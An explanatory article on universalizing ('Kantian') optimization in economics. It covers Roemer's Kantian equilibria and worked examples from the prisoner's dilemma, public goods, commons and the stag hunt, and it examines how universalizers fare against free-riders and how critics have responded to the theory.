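# Free-riders and agents that act on the rule they would want everyone to follow

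## What does it mean to act on the rule you would want everyone to follow?

A person who universalizes asks what would happen if everyone in her position acted as she is thinking of acting, and then takes the action she would most want everyone to take. The idea has a long history in moral philosophy, and parents appeal to it when they ask, "What if everybody did that?" Since the 1970s economists have also built formal models of it, mostly to explain how people escape social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each person does better by taking a little more or giving a little less, but everyone ends up worse off when everyone does so. Overfishing is the textbook case. A group made up entirely of universalizers escapes such dilemmas, but most groups also include people who consider only their own interests and can benefit from the restraint of the others.

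In *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics* (1975), Laffont asked why people in some countries do not leave their beer cans on the beach. One more can on a long beach barely affects the visitor who drops it, while carrying it to a bin takes time and effort. If she weighs only those two things, she drops the can. Grafton, Kompas and Long observe in *A brave new world?* (2017) that standard economic models have trouble explaining why so many people make the effort anyway. Laffont's explanation was that people act within a moral framework. On this account, the visitor compares a beach where everyone drops cans with one where nobody does, instead of considering only the effect of her own can.

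Laffont took the rule from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Kant thought that morality rests on one unconditional command, the categorical imperative, which he put in several ways. One of these, the formula of universal law, which Kant defends in *The Categorical Imperative*, is roughly to act only on a principle that you could at the same time want everyone to act on. Kant called the principle behind an action a "maxim".

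In this literature, "Kantian" nearly always refers to the economists' version of Kant's test, which judges actions by their payoffs. Kant himself tested maxims, and not by adding up who gets what. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, notes that the economists' version is closer to rule-consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them.

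### Two questions about one game

The smallest social dilemma has two players, and each must either cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A player who cooperates loses 1, and the other player gains 2. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with yours listed first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
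| **You defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call any game with this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. John Roemer, a Yale economist who developed Laffont's idea into a full theory, compares two ways of approaching it. In *How we cooperate*, he writes that a selfish player asks "given what others are playing, what is the best strategy for me?" If the other player cooperates, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so a selfish player defects, and two selfish players get 0 each.

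The universalizing player instead asks which single strategy they would most like everyone to play. They therefore compare only the outcomes in which both players act the same way. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, so a universalizing player cooperates, and two of them playing together get 1 each.

A person who decides by the selfish question is a *selfish optimizer*, also called a "Nash optimizer", "Nasher" or "Nashian" in the literature. A person who decides by the universalizing question is a *universalizer*. Neither needs to care about the other player. The universalizer in this game prefers a payoff of 1 for herself to a payoff of 0, and the other player's payoff plays no part in her reasoning. Roemer stresses this point with the example of two people who build a house together because each needs somewhere to live, and neither has to value the other's shelter.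 An altruist who cared about the other player's payoff as much as her own would also cooperate here, but her reason would be that cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

The universalizer does not have to believe that her choice will cause the other player's choice. She asks "What if we all did this?" to test an action, and other people may in fact act differently.

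### From a question to an equilibrium

Economists usually study games by looking for equilibria, which are sets of actions, one for each player, that no player would change, given how they choose. The standard kind is the *Nash equilibrium*, introduced by the mathematician John Nash, in which no player can gain by changing their action alone. In the two-player dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

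A *simple Kantian equilibrium* is a single action that every player would most like all the players to take. If V is a player's payoff, x* is a simple Kantian equilibrium when, for each player, V(x*, x*, …, x*) is at least as large as V(x, x, …, x) for every other action x. In the two-player dilemma that action is cooperation. Players in identical positions all face the same comparison, so they agree on the answer. They also do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium in which everyone acts alike, because that equilibrium is one of the options they compared.

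The rule a universalizer would choose can depend on which actions are available. Suppose both players can randomize, each cooperating with the same probability p. Each then expects p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2, which simplifies to p, so both do best by always cooperating. Now raise the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 2 to 4. The expected payoff becomes 3p − 2p², which peaks at p = ¾. Universalizers would then want everyone to defect a quarter of the time, because each would earn 1.125 on average, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. The condition that Roemer (2015) derives in *How we cooperate … perhaps* amounts to saying that universalizers cooperate fully if a defector and a cooperator together earn no more than two cooperators do. The payoffs in the table satisfy it (2 − 1 is less than 1 + 1). The calculations get harder when there are more actions to choose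 from, and Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, counts computational intractability among the problems of Kantian equilibria in finite games.

A more serious problem arises when the players are not in identical positions. Roemer's usual example is a lake shared by a community of fishers. The more hours they fish in total, the fewer fish each hour brings, and each fisher keeps her own catch. A selfish optimizer ignores that her extra hour makes everyone else's hours less productive, so in Nash equilibrium the fishers fish too much, which is the tragedy of the commons. If all the fishers are alike, they can ask how many hours each would like everyone to fish, and the simple Kantian equilibrium prevents overfishing. If some are stronger or have better boats, they will name different numbers, and usually no simple Kantian equilibrium exists.

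Where equal actions are not available, Roemer compares equal *changes* instead. Suppose a fisher is thinking of fishing 5% longer. She asks whether she would be glad if everyone fished 5% longer, and goes ahead only if she would. Roemer's *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) defines a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium* as a set of actions at which no player would like everyone's action scaled up or down by the same factor. In symbols, each player's payoff V(rE₁, …, rEₙ) is largest at r = 1, where E₁ to Eₙ are the players' efforts. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2019) recalls that he arrived at the simpler idea for identical players twenty years after this one.

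As an example of the test, suppose two fishers share a lake, where each hour of fishing brings in 44 fish minus one for every hour the two fish in total. Each fisher's payoff is their catch minus their effort, measured in fish. The effort is half the square of her hours for the stronger fisher and the full square of his hours for the weaker one. If both are selfish optimizers, she fishes 12 hours and he fishes 8, which gives her a payoff of 216 and him 128. Those hours fail the universalizing test because both fishers would like everyone to cut back. If both cut their hours by 5%, she would get about 220 and he would get about 132. The hours that pass are 11 for her and 5.5 for him. If both then scaled their hours by a factor r, she would get 484r − 242r² and he would get half of that. Both payoffs are largest at r = 1, so neither fisher wants everyone to fish more or less.

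### When universalizing avoids waste

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Roemer's main result applies to games in which each person's action always helps the others, as a contribution to a public good does, or always harms them, as fishing does. In these games every simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and so is every multiplicative Kantian equilibrium in which everyone's action is above zero. Nash equilibria in these games typically are not. For the lake, Roemer proves the stronger result that even a planner who could redistribute the catch in any way could not make one fisher better off without making another worse off.

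The reason is easiest to see on the lake. A selfish optimizer ignores the harm that her extra hour does to others. When she imagines everyone else adding hours too, their hours harm her in the same way, so she takes that harm into account without having to care about anyone. She counts it in exactly the right amount, though Roemer remarks in *Kantian optimization* (2012) that this is not obvious.

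The outcome can be inefficient when one person's action sometimes helps and sometimes harms the others. Roemer's 2015 paper gives an example from the "battle of the sexes", a game about a couple who would rather go out together but disagree about whether to see boxing or dance. If each sets a probability of choosing each event and both apply the universalizing test, then for some payoffs a different pair of probabilities would be better for both.

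The requirement that actions be above zero rules out the case where nobody contributes. That case would otherwise pass the multiplicative test, because doubling everyone's contribution would still give zero. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a public good shared by two people, where two universalizers have two equilibria, one at zero and one at the efficient contribution. The model does not determine which one they reach, so Sloev and Lianos assume, as a convention, that they reach the efficient one.

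Scaling also fits some ways of sharing better than others. Hunters who divide the kill equally have a different problem from fishers who keep what they catch, since each hunter is tempted to nap while the others work. Roemer finds that the multiplicative test does not lead to full efficiency here, but that an additive test does, in which the hunter asks how he would feel if everyone took a two-hour nap. So what "doing the same" means has to match how the group shares its proceeds, and it is unclear how often real people would find the right version. Roemer thinks that many people ask the simple question, about one action for everybody, and he calls the multiplicative and additive versions "not natural".

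Efficiency also does not guarantee that everyone gains. In the two-fisher example, the stronger fisher's payoff rises from 216 to 242 when both universalize, but the weaker one's falls from 128 to 121. Grillo raises the same objection with a public good. Two people have incomes of 1 and 3, and each values the product of the shared good and her own private spending. In Nash equilibrium the poorer person gives nothing, the richer one gives 1.5, and their payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25. In the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium each gives half her income and the payoffs are 1 and 3, so the poorer person could reasonably object to calling this cooperation. Grillo's remedy is to count actions as alike when they bring everyone equal gains over the Nash outcome, which requires comparing one person's gains with another's. The problem does not arise when the players are in identical positions, as they are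 in the two-player dilemma.

### Groups in which everyone asks the same question

In Laffont's original model, identical people contributed to a public good. Each assumed that the others would give whatever she gave, and the group provided the efficient amount without a tax. Roemer's papers of 2010, 2015 and 2019 extended the idea to people who differ in skill and taste but still reason the same way. His equilibria are sets of actions at which every player is content after applying the universalizing test. Grafton, Kompas and Long point out that Laffont and Roemer both analysed only games in which all the players act in the Kantian way.

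Roemer recognizes that real groups are more mixed than this. He thinks people recycle at home, even when no one would notice or punish them for not doing so, because they are doing what they would like everyone to do. Some people don't recycle, he says, because not everyone thinks this way. He also thinks this way of thinking requires trust. In a true one-off encounter, with no shared history or custom to build on, he considers the selfish choice rational.

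But a universalizer's test doesn't account for people who don't use it. A fisher who imagines everyone cutting back by 5% includes the selfish optimizer in the next boat, who has no intention of cutting back. He may well fish longer, since her restraint has left more fish in the lake. Someone who gains from others' cooperation without cooperating himself is a *free-rider*. What happens to the universalizers, and to the group, when some members are free-riders?

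## How much does a universalizer lose to free-riders?

A universalizer can lose to free-riders in two ways. She suffers an *absolute loss* if she ends up worse off than if everyone, herself included, had acted selfishly. She has a *relative disadvantage* if she earns less than the free-riders around her, even if she earns more than she would in an all-selfish group. Absolute loss matters to someone who only wants cooperation to leave her no worse off. Relative disadvantage matters more where people copy whoever earns the most, because it then affects whether universalizers survive in the long run.

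The size of both losses depends on the game. The examples below use the simplest kind of universalizer, who asks what would happen if everyone took the same action and ignores what the others actually do. The figures for the three main games come from arithmetic on their payoff rules, not from any published study.

### Meeting strangers in the two-player dilemma

Suppose a universalizer plays the two-player dilemma with strangers from a large population. A share ν of them are selfish optimizers, who always defect, and the rest are universalizers, who always cooperate. She gets 1 from each cooperator and −1 from each defector, so she averages (1 − ν) − ν, or 1 − 2ν. A selfish optimizer gets 2 from each cooperator and nothing from other defectors, so he averages 2(1 − ν).

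If everyone were selfish, everyone would get 0. The universalizer does worse than that when more than half of the population defects. If a quarter defects, she averages 0.5 and the defectors average 1.5. If three quarters defect, she averages −0.5 and they average 0.5. The gap is 1 at every share of defectors, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whether the partner cooperates or defects.

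Other payoffs would change these numbers. Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, write the dilemma in a general form, in which a player who cooperates with a defector gets a, which is below 0, and the defector gets b, which is above 1. If ν is the share of defectors, the gap between the two types is (1 − ν)(b − 1) + ν(−a). Neither part can be negative and at least one is always positive, so universalizers always have a relative disadvantage. They suffer an absolute loss once the share of defectors exceeds 1/(1 − a). If a cooperator loses 4 instead of 1 when meeting a defector, that threshold falls from a half to a fifth. The threshold does not depend on b, because a larger b raises the free-riders' payoff without lowering the universalizers'.

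Unlike the universalizer here, Curry and Roemer's Kantian players know how common selfish players are and stop cooperating when there are too many, which spares them an absolute loss. But if players cannot tell whom they are facing, the selfish ones still earn more than the Kantians whenever the Kantians cooperate.

### A public good for ten people

Suppose ten people can each contribute to a shared good, such as a flood wall. Each receives the sum of all the contributions and pays a cost equal to half the square of their own. Adding a little to a contribution of x costs about x per unit and returns 1 per unit to the contributor, so a selfish optimizer contributes 1. A universalizer imagines all ten people contributing the same amount x, which would give her a net benefit of 10x − x²/2. This is largest when x is 10, so she contributes 10.

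If all ten are selfish, each gets 10 − 0.5, or 9.5. If all ten universalize, each gets 100 − 50, or 50. If k of them universalize and the rest are selfish, the contributions add up to 10k + (10 − k), or 9k + 10. Each universalizer gets this total minus 50, or 9k − 40, while each selfish person gets it minus 0.5, or 9k + 9.5.

| Universalizers among the ten | Each universalizer gets | Each selfish person gets |
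|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 1 | −31 | 18.5 |
| 4 | −4 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 41 | 90.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A group with four universalizers earns a total of 257, compared with 95 for an all-selfish group. Each of the six free-riders earns 36 more than they would in the all-selfish group, while each universalizer earns 13.5 less. With six or more universalizers, the universalizers also earn more than they would in an all-selfish group, though each still earns 49.5 less than a free-rider.

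The game has this tipping point because a universalizer's extra cost is fixed, while her benefit grows with the number of universalizers. Her cost is 49.5 higher than a selfish person's. Each universalizer, herself included, adds 9 units to the shared good, and each unit is worth 1 to her. With five universalizers she gains 45, less than her extra cost, and with six she gains 54, so she comes out ahead.

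Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) defined this tipping point for dilemmas in which many people choose between two options. It is the smallest number of cooperators who do better than if nobody cooperated, even though everyone else free-rides. Schelling noted that such a group can be worth joining even for people who resent the free-riders, though they would do even better by staying out. In the ten-person game, each member of a group of six universalizers gets 14. If one of them turned selfish, she would get 54.5 and the other five would get 5 each, which is less than the 9.5 they would get if everyone were selfish.

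A universalizer contributes more in a larger group, because she gives what would be best if everyone gave the same, which is n in a group of n people. The tipping point is any number of universalizers above (n + 1)/2, so it always takes slightly more than half the group. If she is the only universalizer, she loses (n − 1)²/2, which grows roughly with the square of the group size. That loss is 40.5 in a group of ten and about 4,900 in a group of a hundred.

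A universalizer who uses the multiplicative test loses less, because that test starts from what people actually contribute. Doubling a free-rider's contribution of 1 adds only 1, so she expects little from him and holds back somewhat herself. Sloev and Lianos prove that in a two-person public good game, she still gives more than a selfish optimizer would. She earns less than the free-rider and less than she would if both were selfish, while he earns more than he would in that case.

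In a two-person flood-wall game, two selfish optimizers get 1.5 each. When the simplest universalizer plays a free-rider, she gives 2 and he gives 1, so she gets 1 and he gets 2.5. If she uses the multiplicative test instead, she gives about 1.62 and gets 1.31, and he gets 2.12. In the ten-person game, the multiplicative test lowers the tipping point from six universalizers to three.

### A commons for four users

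Each free-rider in the flood-wall game contributes 1 whatever the others do, but free-riders on a commons take more when others take less.

Suppose four users share a resource, and a user who takes x earns x times (20 minus the total taken). A selfish optimizer does best by taking half of what the other three leave out of the 20. If the others take 4 each, they leave 8, so the optimizer also takes 4. Four selfish users therefore take 4 each and earn 4 × (20 − 16) = 16 each. A universalizer chooses the x that would earn the most if all four users took it. Each would then earn x(20 − 4x), which is largest when x is 2.5, so four universalizers earn 25 each.

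When one universalizer shares the resource with three selfish users, she takes 2.5, which is 1.5 less than a selfish user would take in her place. If the other three kept taking 4, she would earn 13.75 and they would earn 22 each. But her restraint leaves more for them, so each increases their take to 4.375. Together they take an extra 1.125, which offsets 75% of her reduction. Each unit taken is then worth 4.375, so she earns about 10.9 and they earn about 19.1 each.

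| Universalizers among the four | Each free-rider takes | Total taken | Each universalizer earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | – | 16 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 13.75 | 15.6 | 39.1 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 25 | – |

Even when three of the four users universalize, they earn only 15.6 each, slightly less than the 16 they would earn if all four were selfish, while the single free-rider earns 39.1. The universalizers fall below 16 because the free-rider expands its take above 4. If free-riders kept taking 4, two universalizers would earn 17.5 each and three would earn 21.25 each, so two would be enough to avoid an absolute loss, whereas with expansion all four users have to universalize.

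Free-riders on the commons take more when others take less. Each unit a user takes earns him 20 minus the total taken, so other people's restraint raises his reward for taking more. In the flood-wall game, by contrast, an extra unit of contribution is worth 1 to the person who gives it, however much the others give, so his best choice never changes. A single free-rider on the commons undoes half of the others' restraint, two undo two thirds, and three undo three quarters. In general, m free-riders undo m/(m + 1) of it, so 99 of them would undo 99%.

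Free-riders never undo all of the universalizers' restraint, though. *The Tragedy of the Commons and Socialization* (Bezin and Ponthière, 2019) shows this in a more general model of shepherds who graze sheep on common land. Some shepherds keep the number of sheep they would want everyone to keep, regardless of how many others do the same. As the share of these shepherds grows, each selfish shepherd keeps more sheep, but the total number of sheep still falls. In the four-user commons, too, each additional universalizer reduces the total taken, which falls from 16 to 10.

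Universalizers also earn more as their number grows, from 10.9 with one to 12.5 with two and 15.6 with three. In the climate model of *A brave new world?*, in which universalizers count only one another, both types likewise gain as the share of universalizers rises. But as the table shows, a universalizer can still earn less than she would in an all-selfish group. Her disadvantage relative to the selfish members also grows, from 8.2 with one universalizer to 23.4 with three, whereas it stays constant in the two-player dilemma and the flood-wall game.

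A few free-riders do less damage in groups larger than four. If ten users share the same resource, universalizers take 1 each, and eight of them are enough to avoid an absolute loss. With eight, the universalizers earn 4 each, compared with about 3.3 in an all-selfish group, while the two free-riders earn 16 each. In very large groups, the share of universalizers needed falls to about two thirds, which is still more than the flood-wall game requires.

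Schelling contrasts whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to conserve whales. The lighthouse only needs enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, and it does no harm if other people use the light. But if enough whalers stay outside a conservation agreement, he says, no number of restrained whalers can come out ahead. Restraint can also draw in new users, as in Schelling's example of a turnpike with an unlimited supply of cars waiting to use it, where congestion stays the same however many drivers cut back.

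### When a lost hunt benefits nobody

A universalizer can also do badly with a partner who gains nothing from her cooperation. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) takes its example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined hunters trying to catch a stag together. The hunt succeeds only if everyone stays at his post, but each hunter can leave to chase a passing hare. In Skyrms's two-player version, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

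A universalizer compares 4 with 3 and hunts stag. A selfish optimizer does best by matching the other player, so he hunts stag if he expects the other to hunt stag, and hare if he expects hare. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

If the universalizer meets a hare hunter in the stag hunt, she gets 0, which is 3 less than if both had hunted hare. She loses because she failed to match the other player, but he gains nothing from her loss, since he would also get 3 with another hare hunter. In the two-player dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 and the defector gains 2.

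Skyrms calculates that stag hunters do better than hare hunters when they make up more than 75% of the population. If a share s of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter averages 4s, while a hare hunter gets 3. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the general rule that if a stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth a, the threshold share is a, so the threshold rises with the value of a hare.

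Since hare hunters always get 3, a universalizer who hunts stag stops making an absolute loss at the same point where she starts to earn more than they do. Unlike the flood-wall game, this game has no range in which cooperating brings a gain but free-riding brings a larger one. Above the threshold, a selfish optimizer who knows the odds will also hunt stag. Skyrms reports that groups playing the game repeatedly in the laboratory behave much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that start with enough stag hunters almost always end up all hunting stag, while hare hunters take over in groups that start with too few.

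Roemer has claimed that in pure coordination games, people who reason as Kantians drive selfish optimizers to extinction. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, replies that they do not always. The threshold gives one reason to doubt Roemer's claim, since a few universalizers in a population of committed hare hunters would mostly hunt stag alone and go hungry.

The same two people may face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether they will meet again. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. The players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" rule, under which a player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. Two trigger players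 expect 5 each in total, and two defectors expect 2.5 each. When a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player expects 1.5 and the defector expects 4.5.

The defector still gains at the trigger player's expense, because he exploits her in the first round. But he would get 5 by following the trigger rule himself, so defecting is no longer his best reply to her. If more than two thirds of the people he might meet follow the trigger rule, he does better by following it too.

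## Why does Kantian equilibrium assume that everyone reasons alike?

A universalizer loses to free-riders because she chooses as if they will change their actions along with her, and they do not. The definition of Kantian equilibrium contains the same assumption, because it compares everyone taking an action x* only with everyone taking some other action. How much this matters depends on whether a person who asks "What if everyone did this?" is predicting what the others will do, proposing a plan to them, or applying a moral standard to herself.

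### Comparing outcomes that cannot occur

In the two-player dilemma, a universalizer cooperates because she considers only the two outcomes in which both players act alike. Natalie Gold writes in her review of Roemer's 2019 book *How we cooperate* that the other two are "knocked out", and with them the chance of gaining at the other player's expense. The universalizer also ignores the risk of losing to the other player. If he is a selfish optimizer, he will defect, so she cannot reach the mutual cooperation she is aiming for. She gets −1 by cooperating, when she would have got 0 by defecting.

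The multiplicative test has the same problem. In the two-person flood-wall game that Sloev and Lianos' result covers, the free-rider gives 1 and the universalizer gives x. She imagines scaling both contributions by a factor r, which would give her a payoff of r(x + 1) − r²x²/2. She keeps her contribution if this is largest at r = 1, which requires x² = x + 1, so she gives about 1.62. If she considers giving 10% less, she imagines the free-rider giving 10% less too, and her expected payoff falls slightly, from 1.31 to 1.30, so she doesn't change her contribution. In reality he would still give 1, and her payoff would rise to 1.40. If she kept his contribution fixed in her test, the condition would become x² = x, and she would give 1, as a selfish optimizer does, so the extra 0.62 or so comes from imagining that his contribution moves with hers.

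Nash equilibrium also describes a group whose members all reason in the same way, but a selfish optimizer does not rely on this, because he takes other people's actions as given, whatever their reasons. *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2017) states the difference formally. A selfish player has to estimate the others' actions to calculate his own, but a universalizer's calculation does not include them, so she need not know the other players' payoffs or worry about what they will do. A selfish player with a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do, can also ignore the others, but unlike the universalizer he has to consider what they might do to establish that his action is always best.

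Roemer complained in 2015 that economists have a detailed account of how people compete and almost none of how they cooperate. The cooperative game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern starts from what each coalition could obtain if its members worked together, but leaves out how they manage to do so. Roemer wanted to explain this, so he began with people who do cooperate and asked how they might choose their actions.

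Roemer's efficiency result also depends on this assumption. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2017) proves it for games with identical players, such as fishers on a lake. Suppose some other pattern of fishing made at least one fisher better off than in the Kantian equilibrium and nobody worse off. If everyone cut back to the hours of the fisher who fishes least in that pattern, she would do at least as well as before, because there would be more fish left for her. So she would rather have everyone fish her hours than x* hours. But x* was the number of hours she would most like everyone to fish, so no such pattern exists. The argument holds when all the fishers choose x* and fails if even one of them fishes more.

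Even people who all universalize have to agree on what counts as doing the same thing. Gold borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, where two people lose the connection during a phone call. If both call back, both get the engaged tone, and if neither does, the conversation is over. Neither "Call back" nor "Don't call back" works as a shared rule, but "Call back if you made the original call" does. Lewis thought that descriptions like this could be contrived, and Gold objects that Roemer's theory depends on them.

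Disagreement between universalizers may do little harm, though. Suppose that, of the two fishers who share a lake, the stronger one imagines both changing their hours by the same percentage, while the weaker one imagines both adding or dropping the same number of hours. She then fishes about 10.2 hours and gets 223 fish, and he fishes about 6.8 hours and gets 137. Their total is 2 fish lower than if both thought in percentages, but each still does better than when both were selfish. If the weaker fisher is selfish instead, both fish 8.8 hours. She then gets 194 fish, 22 fewer than when both were selfish, and he gets 155, 27 more.

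### A prediction that others will decide as I do

One defence of the universalizer's comparison is that the outcomes she leaves out cannot happen. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre quote a passage in which Roemer makes this argument. He supposes both players know that the game is symmetric and that they reason equally well. Whatever one decides, the other will decide too, so each need only consider outcomes in which both act alike. On this reading, a player's choice is evidence of what the other player will choose.

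The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this kind of argument the "fallacy of the twins". Even if two equally rational players will choose alike, that does not favour cooperation, since two defectors also choose alike. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, and two players who reason equally well will both notice this and defect.

Evidential decision theorists, who recommend the action that a person would be gladdest to learn she had taken, reject this reply and would still cooperate with an exact copy of themselves. But the other player has to be a good copy. If he cooperates with probability p, she expects 2p − 1 from cooperating and 2p from defecting, so cooperating is better only if it raises p by more than 50 percentage points. Between exact copies it raises p from 0 to 1. With a selfish optimizer it doesn't raise p at all, because he defects either way. If a share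 ν of the population is selfish and the rest are copies of her, it raises p by 1 − ν, so she should cooperate only while fewer than half are selfish. Someone who universalizes because she predicts that others will act as she does should therefore stop when she learns that most of them are free-riders.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre add that a game's symmetry is not enough to justify considering only matching actions. In one of their examples, two players get 10 each if both choose "circle", 6 each if both choose "square" and 100 each if they choose differently. The players might be two people who eat well only if one hunts and the other gathers. The game is symmetric, yet players who consider only matching choices both choose circle and get 10. If they can also randomize, using the same probabilities, they average at most about 54 each.

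Their experiments also suggest that prediction is not the main reason why people cooperate. They gave 46 people a one-off prisoner's dilemma, with €10 each for mutual cooperation and €6 each for mutual defection. A defector who met a cooperator got €15 and the cooperator got €1. Thirteen of the 46, or 28%, cooperated. In another version, the participants knew for certain that the other player was cooperating. Cooperation rose to 49%, even though participants no longer had any reason to use their own choice to predict the other player's.

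Confusion about the payoffs probably doesn't explain why the cooperators cooperated. When the experimenters offered another twenty people the same payoffs, but with the temperature in Istanbul replacing the other person's choice, all twenty took the option that paid more whatever the temperature.

### A plan that needs trust

The rise from 28% to 49% is easier to explain if some people want to cooperate but are afraid to do so alone. This fits Roemer's view that universalizing requires trusting that others will act on the same answer. His 2017 draft adds a second condition, solidarity, by which he means that people have a common interest.

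Roemer also considers how many others must take part before people join in. A person might recycle only if she sees or reads that at least a fraction q of her community recycles, and q differs from person to person. He calls such people "conditional Kantians". The social theorist Jon Elster reserves "Kantian" for people whose q is 0, who act whatever the others do, and calls those with a q between 0 and 1 "quasi-moral". In Roemer's scheme, selfish optimizers have a q of 1 and never join. Participation settles where the share of people willing to recycle equals the share who already do. In his example, this happens at some level between none and all. Nobody recycling and everybody recycling are also equilibria, but a small disturbance would move the community away from either.

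With thresholds like these, a few free-riders can do far more damage than their own free-riding causes. In Roemer's example of a strike, workers who are all alike and universalize each choose the probability of striking that would give them the highest expected income if everyone chose it, and this is often 1. He thinks that unions may need to punish strike-breakers only to control a fairly small number of selfish optimizers, so it is wrong to infer from the punishment that most strikers act out of fear. But if the strikers are conditional Kantians, a few selfish workers who cross the picket line can lead others to follow until the strike collapses.

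Suppose that ten workers are on strike. One will strike only if all nine others do, the next only if at least eight do, the next only if at least seven do, and so on down to one who would strike alone. While all ten strike, everyone's condition is met. Now replace the worker who would strike alone with a selfish one, who goes back to work. Each remaining striker now sees eight others on strike, so the worker who needed nine goes back as well. Each of the rest then sees seven, so the worker who needed eight goes back, and this continues until nobody is on strike. If the other nine had each needed only five others, they would all have stayed on strike.

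A threshold protects a universalizer from an absolute loss only if it is high enough for the game. She needs at least five of the other nine people to universalize in the flood-wall game, but all three of the others on the four-user commons. A threshold of two thirds would therefore protect her in the first game but not in the second. A universalizer with a threshold also has to estimate how many others will cooperate, which a simple universalizer never does. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that a group of conditional Kantians is in equilibrium only if these estimates are correct.

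More basically, trust removes only one of the two reasons to defect. In the stag hunt, a player who trusts her partner has no reason to leave her post. In the two-player dilemma, she no longer fears exploitation, but she can still do better by defecting. About half of the experiment's participants defected even when certain that the other player was cooperating.

Roemer therefore needs something besides trust to explain why people do not exploit those they trust. He says some people cooperate because they fear punishment or worry that nobody will want to deal with them in future, but he thinks many do so because they believe it is right. The experiment gives this some support. The reason cooperators most often picked from a list was that cooperating raised the players' joint earnings, and the next most common was that it was the choice they would like everybody to make. Bosch-Domènech and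 Silvestre concede that it is hard to distinguish universalizers from people who just value a good result for the group with experiments like theirs.

### A standard that makes no forecast

A person can also ask "What if everyone did this?" without expecting anyone to do it. Economists sometimes switch between the two meanings within a sentence. In *Comments on John Roemer's first welfare theorem of market socialism* (Maniquet, 2019), each worker supposes that the others "will (or should)" adjust their working hours along with her. A single free-rider proves her wrong if she thinks that they *will*, but not if she thinks that they *should*, because he has then only failed to do what he ought to do.

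Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre illustrate the difference with a vote on mandatory recycling. A voter may support a law that would force everyone, including her, to recycle, but not recycle without it, because her own rubbish has almost no effect. She would join a plan that made everyone recycle, but she does not accept Kant's principle, by which she should recycle whether or not other people do.

Under the moral standard Maniquet describes, Kantian optimizers remain selfish in their goals but take only the advantages that everyone could take at the same time. This is why a universalizer does not defect on a trusted partner in the two-player dilemma, because she could get 2 by defecting, but both players cannot get 2 at once.

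Taken literally, however, Maniquet's description requires less of her than the formal test does. Suppose she knows that the other player will defect. If she defects too, both get 0, and she has taken no advantage that was not also open to him. So a person can refuse to exploit others without letting them exploit her. The universalizing test requires her to cooperate and get −1, because it does not depend on what the other player is actually doing. A moral defence of Kantian equilibrium has to justify this stronger requirement, and a dislike of taking unfair advantage is not enough to do so.

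### The exchange of 2020

These issues came up again in a 2020 symposium on *How we cooperate* in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *New issue EJPE now available* lists four comments: Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees on "Kantian Kantian optimization", Itai Sher on the normative aspects of Kantian equilibrium, Peter Vallentyne on the rationality of cooperation, and Jean-François Laslier on whether Kantians drive others to extinction.

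Braham and van Hees observed that Roemer's theory prescribes an action, whereas Kant's imperative concerns the maxim behind an action. Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, presumes they are correct. The distinction matters for free-riders because a maxim can include a condition about other people, such as "cooperate with people who would cooperate with you" instead of simply "cooperate."

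A universalizer who compares maxims instead of actions still has no reason to prefer either of these if she considers only what would happen if everyone complied. In the two-player dilemma, everyone would cooperate and get 1 under either maxim. The maxims differ only when she meets a defector, in which case she loses 1 by following the unconditional maxim and nothing by following the conditional one. To choose between them, she has to consider what happens when some people do not comply, which Roemer's definition leaves out.

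Laslier's comment presents an evolutionary model in which selfish optimizers do not always die out, even in pure coordination games. This implies that the assumption that everyone reasons alike cannot be defended on the ground that universalizers would eventually drive selfish optimizers to extinction.

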